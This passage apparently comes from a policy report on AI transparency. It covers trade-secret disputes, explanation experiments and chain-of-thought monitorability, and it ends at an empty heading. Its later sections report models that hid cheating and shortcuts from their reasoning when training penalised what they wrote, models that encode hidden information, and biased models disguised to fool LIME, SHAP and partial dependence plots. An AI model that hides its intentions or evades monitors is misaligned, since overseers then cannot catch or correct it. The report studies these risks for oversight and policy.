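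Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI had called the datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its original complaint, a claim a company could make about anything it keeps secret.

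The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than political speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. He did not believe that information about training data was useless to consumers, but he left open whether California had demanded more than it needed. He found the vagueness claim premature and noted that xAI had used "dataset," a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

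xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that this free-speech organisation filed in support of the law, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. xAI made its case to the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the main case continues.

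Shen and colleagues complained that the public learns too little from such summaries, while xAI complains that competitors learn too much. Both could be right, because an expert can learn more from a dataset's name than an illustrator can when she wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings. But xAI has not yet shown that a high-level summary would help anyone copy Grok. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have similar secrets to protect, had published summaries by the time Hattingh wrote about the case for the Institute for Law & AI. If xAI has a stronger example, it can ask the court to review the details under seal.

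### Letting a court or regulator weigh the secret

On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, said that a fuller explanation would reveal a trade secret.

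The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The lender example shows that such an explanation can reveal a simple model if it is too exact, but the court did not require the smallest combined change or numbers to several decimal places.

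When a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much she may see. The court also ruled that a country cannot make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian law did.

This procedure stops the company from deciding the question for itself, as Cofone and Strandburg's error-profile test would. However, the ruling covers only people subject to automated decisions and gives the wider public no right to see training data. It also relies on authorities having the time and expertise to judge whether a claimed secret is real.

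### The reasons developers give

Few developers give specific reasons for withholding information. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the index's 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 indicators and Google on 30, though Google sometimes added reasons for particular items.

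| Information withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and how Google acquired it | Attackers could plant harmful material in the data |
| Computing power and model architecture | It would reveal trade secrets and help with reverse engineering |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
| Total cost of building the model | It would expose highly confidential business information |
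| Some information on distribution and effects | It is complicated to measure |

There is evidence that attackers could plant material in training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that an attacker could have spent about $60 on expired web addresses and controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset. The attack was possible because the dataset was distributed as a public list of addresses. This is a good reason not to publish an exact list of sources that a developer will download again, but a much weaker reason to withhold the dataset's size or languages.

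Google argued that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the training data. Harmless facts can reveal something sensitive together. But that is a reason to withhold one or two of them, or to give a range, whereas Google's models met none of the index's indicators on basic model information and only one of nine on computing. Google's other reasons, about environmental impact and measurement, do not describe any harm from disclosure. Google could publish an estimate and explain its method.

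Developers may have other, unstated reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit. A list of sources could help a rival choose better data, but it could also help an author prove that the company used her book without permission. Either risk gives the company the same incentive to call the list a trade secret.

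### What copying costs and what it saves

Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to discover and $10 million to copy, and four developers want it. If each discovers it in secret, they spend $400 million in total. If one discovers and publishes it and the other three copy it, they spend $130 million and have $270 million left for other research.

However, the first developer will do the research only if it expects a return. Suppose the research costs $100 million, and the method would earn the developer $150 million with a year's head start but only $60 million if rivals could copy it at once. If it must publish immediately, it would lose $40 million, so it may wait for someone else to do the research. If every developer waits, nobody discovers the method. Publishing after a year would preserve the first developer's profit and still save work for any rival that had not yet begun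 its own search.

Free-riding is therefore a serious objection to disclosures that make copying much easier, such as working code, full training recipes or large amounts of raw reasoning. It is a weak objection to disclosing something like a data centre's water use, because a competitor that learns this still has to find the training method for itself.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, which later competed with Google's own products. Google lost an advantage by publishing, but the rest of the field was able to build on the design for years. Companies sometimes publish despite this risk because it helps them recruit researchers and encourages others to build on their technology.

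Genetics offers a better measurement of how restrictions affect later work. The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did, and for up to two years it charged companies for using its data and restricted redistribution. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20% to 30%. Her study did not measure how much the prospect of profit had encouraged Celera to sequence the genes, and AI research may respond differently. But the study suggests that even temporary restrictions can do lasting harm to research, which developers leave out when they count only what they would lose by disclosing.

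### Disclosure and the race between developers

Some people worry more about developers' speed than their profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, since more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried that as developers approach very advanced AI, openness could make it harder for a leader to slow down, which it may need to do to make its system safe.

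A developer that is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months for safety work can do that work and still finish first. If publishing its research has cut its lead to three months, it must choose between skipping some of the work and being overtaken. The rival, which may be less careful, faces the same pressure. Bostrom concluded that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make it impossible for a developer to take any safety measure that causes delay and still win the race. He thought that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably beneficial.

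The argument for secrecy depends on the leading developer using its extra time for safety. It might spend that time on products or extending its lead, and if its work were secret, outsiders could not easily tell. Secrecy would also prevent other developers from learning about dangers the leader had already found. The case for keeping methods secret is therefore stronger when the developer lets someone check how it uses its lead.

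A harder question is whether developers should disclose how fast they are advancing. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams could improve their chance of winning by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut corners. But the model did not include a government or public that could use the same information to slow the race.

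Secrecy can also speed up a race, because competitors may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and demanded a faster build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown far fewer Soviet missiles than they had feared. A government that cannot see how fast AI companies are advancing may likewise overreact to rumours or, if developers play down their progress, prepare too late.

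A developer can also disclose how fast its research is accelerating without revealing how it achieves this. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's accelerating research, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is plausible for details of its methods, but an overall estimate of the acceleration gives rivals much less to copy. The estimate may still encourage them to hurry, but without it governments and the public cannot judge whether anyone needs to slow down.

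## When more information leaves readers worse informed

Disclosure can harm readers who misunderstand it, as well as helping those who understand it to copy a training method or game a stress test. A doctor may make a worse decision with an explanation of an AI system than without one, for three reasons. She may get so much detail that she overlooks what matters (overload). The explanation may make her trust the system more than its record justifies (unearned confidence). Or the organisation may have written the explanation to deceive her (manipulation). Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a shorter document reduces overload but gives a dishonest organisation more freedom over what to leave out.

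### Too much detail

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) gave 103 students in an online course different amounts of information about their grades. The students graded one another's essays, and software then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw that explanation plus each raw grade and how the software had changed it. Kizilcec then asked all the students how well they understood the process and how fair and accurate they thought it was, and averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

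| What students saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and an account of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, account and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, some explanation raised trust, but more explanation removed the gain. Kizilcec thought the raw grades might have confused them or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. But each figure in the table is based on only about 17 students. Trust is also not the same as understanding, since a student who sees that her graders disagreed widely has a good reason to trust the result less. The experiment therefore shows that detail can reduce trust in an organisation, but not that it leaves people worse informed.

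*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that measured people's mistakes. The 3,800 participants, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants with a model all saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some could see how the model worked. The simplest version used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

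The people who saw this simple version were the best at predicting the model's output. But they were no more likely than others to follow its advice when it was good, and they did worse when it was badly wrong. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for how unusual this was, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

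In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the numbers had probably distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. If so, a one-line warning was enough to solve the problem. The experiments tested people with no special expertise on a single task, so they don't show how an estate agent or an auditor would have done.

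Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, have since turned the idea of overload into a mathematical theory. It describes a user's sense of control over a decision, which grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the amount of information I:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI².

Here μ₀ is how fast a user's sense of control grows without any explanation, while β and γ set how quickly information reduces it. Suppose μ₀ is 0.06 per minute, and β and γ are both 0.01. With one unit of information the rate is +0.04, with two it is zero, and with three it is −0.06. After ten minutes at three units, the average user's sense of control has fallen by 45%, though random changes in attention make it fluctuate. If it falls far enough, the user stops using the AI's help. People with better working memory take longer to reach that point. Under this theory, it is therefore better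 to give information while users are fresh and withhold it once they are tired.

Margondai and Mouloua tested this on simulated users, not people. Their equations also assume that decisions get worse beyond a certain amount of information, so the simulations cannot be evidence of this. The theory is useful for predictions that others can test, such as that users will give up sooner when explanations are more detailed.

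### Confidence that the explanation has not earned

The photocopier experiment that Weller cited is a popular illustration of unearned confidence but weak evidence for it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) found that an empty reason for jumping the queue worked about as well as a real one only for small favours, where the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine. Each of these groups had 15 or 16 people. The empty reason worked on 14 out of 15 people, compared with 9 out of 15 for no reason, a difference of five people.

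For larger favours, the empty reason made no difference. With or without it, 24% of people agreed, while 42% agreed when given the real reason. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason's advantage of 12.5 points over no reason had a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried similar requests on groups of 42 and 96 people and did not reproduce the result. In another of her studies, people were more willing to help someone who felt sick than someone who didn't want to wait, so they were listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

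A much larger experiment suggests that empty explanations still matter in fields like medicine, where high stakes might make people pay more attention. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again, earning more for accurate answers. Half of them also saw the model's written reasons. The model was right in 73% of cases, while the students had scored 62% on their own in an earlier test.

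The model's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The explanations were equally fluent in both cases, and they made students more certain even when the model was wrong. Showing the model's uncertainty didn't help. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues suspect that persuasive explanations made students falsely certain despite the uncertainty they were shown.

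Even so, the explanations helped on average, with a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any model that was right more than 44% of the time. Unfortunately, confident students who knew little gained the most, while able students with a sensible amount of doubt lost 12.4 points when the model was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations only to less competent doctors would be worth 43% more than showing them to everyone. A hospital would then have to decide which doctors to withhold explanations from, based on an experiment with students and exam questions. It could instead ask doctors to commit to a judgement before seeing the explanation, although the medical students had already done this and the explanations still misled them. Either way, the hospital should keep a record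 of every explanation, because someone investigating a mistake would need to know what the doctor could have seen.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites studies in which explanations made systems seem more reliable even when the explanations were wrong. It also cites findings that length and visual cues increased trust further.

### Accurate explanations that hide bias

The medical explanations misled people without anyone intending it. A company can also produce a misleading explanation deliberately, even if every number in it is correct.

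Insurers often use a chart called a partial dependence plot to show how a model's predictions change with one feature, such as age. The software takes every customer's record, changes the age to 20, runs all the records through the model and averages the predictions. It does the same for 21, 22 and so on, and joins the averages into a line. A rising line means the model predicts more claims from older drivers. A flat line seems to mean age makes no difference.

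A flat line can be misleading even if the insurer is honest. Suppose that going from age 30 to 70 raises a city driver's premium by $200 and lowers a rural driver's by $200. With equal numbers of each, the average doesn't change and the line is flat, even though age affects every customer's premium. The line also depends on predictions for customers who couldn't exist. When the software changes everyone's age to 20, for example, some of these 20-year-olds have 30 years of driving experience.

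Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed that a company could exploit these weaknesses. Using almost 100,000 French motor insurance records, they altered a model so that its plots for the driver's age and the car's value became nearly flat, while its predictions for real drivers stayed almost the same. They did the same for age and race using records from COMPAS, the American system that scores defendants. Each point on the altered plots was a true average of the model's predictions, so a regulator who checked the arithmetic would have found no errors.

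Under guidance for US state insurance regulators, companies that use certain complex models are expected to submit plots of this kind. In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, a 2026 article for business leaders, Huang and Hooker warn that a company could satisfy its regulator with a reassuring chart and leave its decisions unchanged, which they call "interpretability arbitrage".

Tools that explain one decision at a time have a similar weakness. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, feed a model many altered copies of a person's record and estimate how much each feature mattered from how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised them from these tools. The table shows how often each tool gave the most weight to a harmless feature instead of race or gender. The last column shows how often the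 model disguised against SHAP still made the same decision as the original.

| Records used | What decided the outcome | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions unchanged (SHAP test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities, by crime rate | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models disguised against LIME always made the same decisions as the originals. Disguising models against SHAP was harder, and in a variant of the test the disguise worked in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the community cases. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Slack's and Xin's teams tested their own models, and neither reported catching a company disguising one.

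Both teams also assumed that the regulator could not inspect the model's code. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a lazy developer who disguises a biased model instead of fixing it. A regulator could not detect the disguise without the original model or the training data, which owners rarely disclose. Manipulated explanations are therefore a reason to give examiners more access. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model changed everyone's gender and compared the results, which is much the same calculation as a partial dependence plot. But they also had the code and the model file, so they could have looked for a disguise.

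Examiners can often skip the explanation and check the model's decisions directly. The model that Slack and colleagues disguised to fool LIME labelled every Black defendant high-risk and nobody else when it was run on real defendants. Anyone who counted its decisions by race would have noticed immediately. Huang and Hooker likewise advise companies to check what a model does to real groups of customers and to treat plots as a starting point. These checks require data on who belongs to which group, which the organisation may not have recorded.

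### What the experiments imply for public disclosure

Most of these experiments studied one person making a quick decision with the information in front of her, so they don't show that companies should publish less. Most members of the public have never heard of a system card, and few will be overloaded by one. Public disclosure usually works through journalists and researchers, who have more time and pass on what they find.

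In the apartment experiments, the numbers that distracted the participants were useful to the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see how much weight the model gave to a bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. They did not recommend secrecy, and added that judges and lawmakers may need to see inside a model to be sure that it doesn't use race. They suggested hiding the workings until a user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first.

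Specialists make mistakes too. The medical students had relevant training, and the regulators who accept partial dependence plots are professionals. Journalists can also pass on errors, as CNBC did in 2024 when it told readers that the word "because" had made people at the photocopier over 50% more likely to agree. That was true only of the small favours. Across everyone asked, the empty reason raised agreement by a third. Gelman could check the story and correct it because the 1978 paper by Langer and colleagues had printed results for every group, not only a summary.

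Publishing the underlying material therefore protects readers from a bad summary if somebody examines it. It helps much less when a doctor or loan officer must act on an explanation within minutes. The experiments are most relevant to laws that require explanations for such people, and Khanna and colleagues want regulators to test these explanations in randomised trials before making them compulsory.

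A useful trial of AI explanations has to include cases where the system is wrong, because an explanation that just makes people agree with the system will look helpful whenever the system is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and lost $0.25 from a bonus for each misjudgement. Some participants saw only the answers, while others also saw an argument that each answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A regulator could use the same method to compare drafts of a notice before requiring companies to send it.

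## Showing a model's reasoning to the public

The medical students read explanations that a model had written for them, but a model writes a chain of thought to help it solve a problem. It can do only so much calculation before it has to produce the next word, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues, as a person does with long division. These notes are not a complete record of its calculations, but overseers value them because the model doesn't write them to impress a reader.

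One argument against showing the notes to the public is that publication would change them. It has four steps:

1. Users who see raw reasoning sometimes find it rude, alarming or dangerous, and blame the developer.
2. The developer responds by training the model to write more acceptable reasoning.
3. The model learns to leave out objectionable thoughts, but may still act on them.
4. Overseers lose evidence that they had relied on to catch bad behaviour.

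This harm can occur without any misuse, because it comes from how the developer responds to ordinary readers. The argument is also convenient for a developer that wants to hide its model's reasoning for other reasons.

### OpenAI's decision to hide raw reasoning

OpenAI faced this choice in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company might one day read a model's reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. But it did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It therefore showed them a summary written by a model, and trained o1 to include any useful ideas from its reasoning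 in its answer.

OpenAI named three factors in its decision to hide o1's raw reasoning: user experience, the option to monitor the reasoning, and "competitive advantage". It did not rank them. Willison, who builds software on such models, was unhappy with the decision. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their models on the reasoning, a practice called distillation. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* added that developers were paying for every token of reasoning but did not receive even the summary.

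Either safety or commercial motives could have led OpenAI to hide its model's reasoning, so the policy alone doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI also hid the reasoning behind maths answers. That reasoning would rarely offend anyone but would be useful to a competitor, so hiding it fits the commercial motive better. However, a single rule for all questions is also simpler to run.

In the same post, OpenAI also reported that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them by building its policies into the chain of thought. This seems to conflict with the promise not to train policy compliance onto the reasoning, though the two can be compatible, since teaching a model what to consider is different from punishing it for a forbidden thought. But a model that has practised reasoning about the rules may also write reasoning that only sounds compliant, and OpenAI did not explain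 how it had avoided this.

### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

The third step of the argument has the best evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for objectionable reasoning reduced its cheating somewhat, but also taught it to hide its intentions when it did cheat.

Google later found a similar effect by accident. During one training run, the automated grader that scored the model's work could also read its reasoning, so it penalized the model for writing about shortcuts as well as for taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The model failed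 to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the change in its solutions, the number it did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to about 46. An overseer who relied entirely on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end, but could still have caught the other 80.

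In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect might differ in a full-scale run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

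OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with models that it did release. In May 2026 it disclosed that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models during training. It found the problem by building a detection tool and checking earlier training runs. OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably not made the models much harder to monitor, and invited comments on a draft of its report.

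Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

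The remaining concern is that the model may have learned to hide rare thoughts. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. Suppose that in one in 1,000 of those attempts the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million, too few to change any average. In a large enough training run, the model might still learn not to mention such goals. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's run was large enough, because the company treats the scale of this training as commercially sensitive.

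The reviewer found the report very reasonable for a reader who trusted OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumed that the company had chosen its evidence selectively. The review still led OpenAI to add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' reasoning several times. A technical error let the scoring system see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists an earlier, smaller error that affected Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication over Opus 4.

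In each of these accidents, a grader inside the company read the model's reasoning. The accidents are evidence that the wrong kind of training can spoil a model's reasoning, but not that showing reasoning to the public leads to such training. Redwood's reviewer also pointed out that training on answers alone can change the reasoning, because a model that learns to write agreeable answers may begin to write agreeable reasoning. A company can therefore lose some of the evidence that reasoning provides even if nobody outside the company sees the reasoning.

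### Training reasoning to be more informative

Training does not have to make reasoning less useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its answer. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For reasoning R and answer A it is

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R),

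where H(A) is a reader's uncertainty about the answer before seeing the reasoning, and H(A | R) is what remains afterwards.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to half of a set of requests. Without seeing the reasoning, a reader can only guess whether a given answer will be harmful, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the reasoning always makes clear which kind of answer is coming, the uncertainty falls to zero, and the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer is 1 bit. If the reasoning looks the same either way, for example because the model writes polite notes even when it goes on to cheat, the mutual information is zero, the worst possible score.

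The method does not require labelling thoughts as good or bad, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to evade. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. The danger therefore comes mainly from rewarding reasoning for how it looks.

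### Whether public display leads to such training

The second step of the argument has much less evidence behind it, because outsiders rarely see why a developer trains a model in a particular way. The most relevant case is DeepSeek, which has shown users the raw reasoning of its R1 model since January 2025.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, an earlier version of R1 produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. The company wanted to share readable reasoning, so it began R1's training with examples in a clear format. It later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced the model's performance. Late in training, it also scored entire responses, including the reasoning, for harmlessness.

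This roughly fits the argument, since DeepSeek intended to display the reasoning and trained it to be presentable. The effect on oversight is less certain. Clearer language makes the reasoning easier to monitor, but penalizing harmful content could teach the model to leave out what a monitor most needs to see. DeepSeek might also have checked the reasoning for harmful content even if it had not planned to show it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so publishing the weights makes the reasoning public too.

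Other developers have left the reasoning unpolished and warned people about it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the model's reasoning and warned them that the reasoning would sound more detached than the answers, because the company had not applied its usual character training to it. OpenAI did not directly supervise the reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and advised developers not to show it to their users unfiltered.

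In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions, then checked how often models that used a hint admitted it in their reasoning. R1, whose reasoning had been through a harmlessness stage in training, did so 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models differed in many other ways, so this does not prove that such training is safe, but it does not support the view that displaying R1's reasoning made the model less candid.

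Users have not clearly demanded politer reasoning either. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a user quoted a scornful summary of the model's thoughts on being asked for the capital of France and called it "kind of amusing". Users were much angrier in 2025, when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers had used the reasoning to find where the model went wrong. In another forum post, *Massive Regression*, a user wrote that the raw reasoning had openly pointed out flaws in his work, while the final answer praised him and avoided the problem.

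Forum posts by software developers are a poor guide to how millions of ordinary users would react, or how a newspaper would cover an offensive passage. A company may also act before anyone complains. But the available evidence suggests that showing a model's reasoning tempts companies to polish it, and that they can resist doing so.

In its 2025 study, OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it. This can remove much of the temptation to polish the original, which overseers can still read in full. However, users cannot tell what the summary leaves out. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing samples of raw reasoning chosen by an outsider, much as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack printed passages from the agents' transcripts.

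### Why hiding the reasoning does not preserve it

Models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor even at companies that keep the raw text from the public. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning reveals. Models could do more without written reasoning when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could give them more control over what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

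Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute gave similar results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. Other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning.

Although none of these causes involves a public audience, they give the public a reason to want information about monitorability, since a company could otherwise lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning without anyone outside knowing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how improvements in text prediction affect the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning.

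### Five indicators of monitorability

The public can learn how useful a model's reasoning is to overseers without reading it. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers regularly report five indicators. They scored 21 candidates on how informative, measurable, checkable and practical each would be, and used the scores to choose the five.

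| Indicator | What outsiders would learn | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether the model still needs to write out complex reasoning | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified third parties only |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the reasoning | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches how the model reached its answer | Scores on several different tests |
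| Detection | Whether monitors catch harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps monitors | Monitors' results with actions only, reasoning only and both |

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because a model's reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may reach an answer first and then make up a justification. Researchers can detect this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need to write something to reach its answer, even if the words bear little relation to the calculation. To test for this, researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, as it should if it depends on what the words say. A model could also encode hidden information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning should make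 the model perform worse.

Uplift measures how much more harmful behaviour a monitor catches when it can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, which shows whether the reasoning is worth protecting. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 90% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A fall to 5 points could mean that the reasoning had become uninformative or that monitors had become better at judging actions.

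Davies and Bearman would give raw reasoning only to outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. They want to prevent distillation and stop the spread of dangerous information that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Their proposal would also reduce display pressure, though they don't give this as a reason. Examiners are looking for bad reasoning, so a developer gains nothing by making it more pleasant for them. Some developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms.

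Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. All three companies fully disclosed uplift and partly disclosed the other four indicators, which Davies and Bearman take as evidence that reporting all five indicators is feasible. The evidence is strong for uplift but weaker for the rest, because a company that publishes one faithfulness test may have reasons, good or bad, for not publishing a full set.

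Davies and Bearman do not prescribe which tests developers should use, partly to make the indicators harder to game. But this lets each developer choose a test that makes its model look good, and they complain that current results are hard to compare. A regulator could fix the method and keep the test cases secret, as with other safety tests.

How reassuring a result is also depends on which model is used for comparison. Davies and Bearman report Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon is no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. But according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. A common test with published results for older models would make such comparisons easier to interpret.

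### The Astra leak

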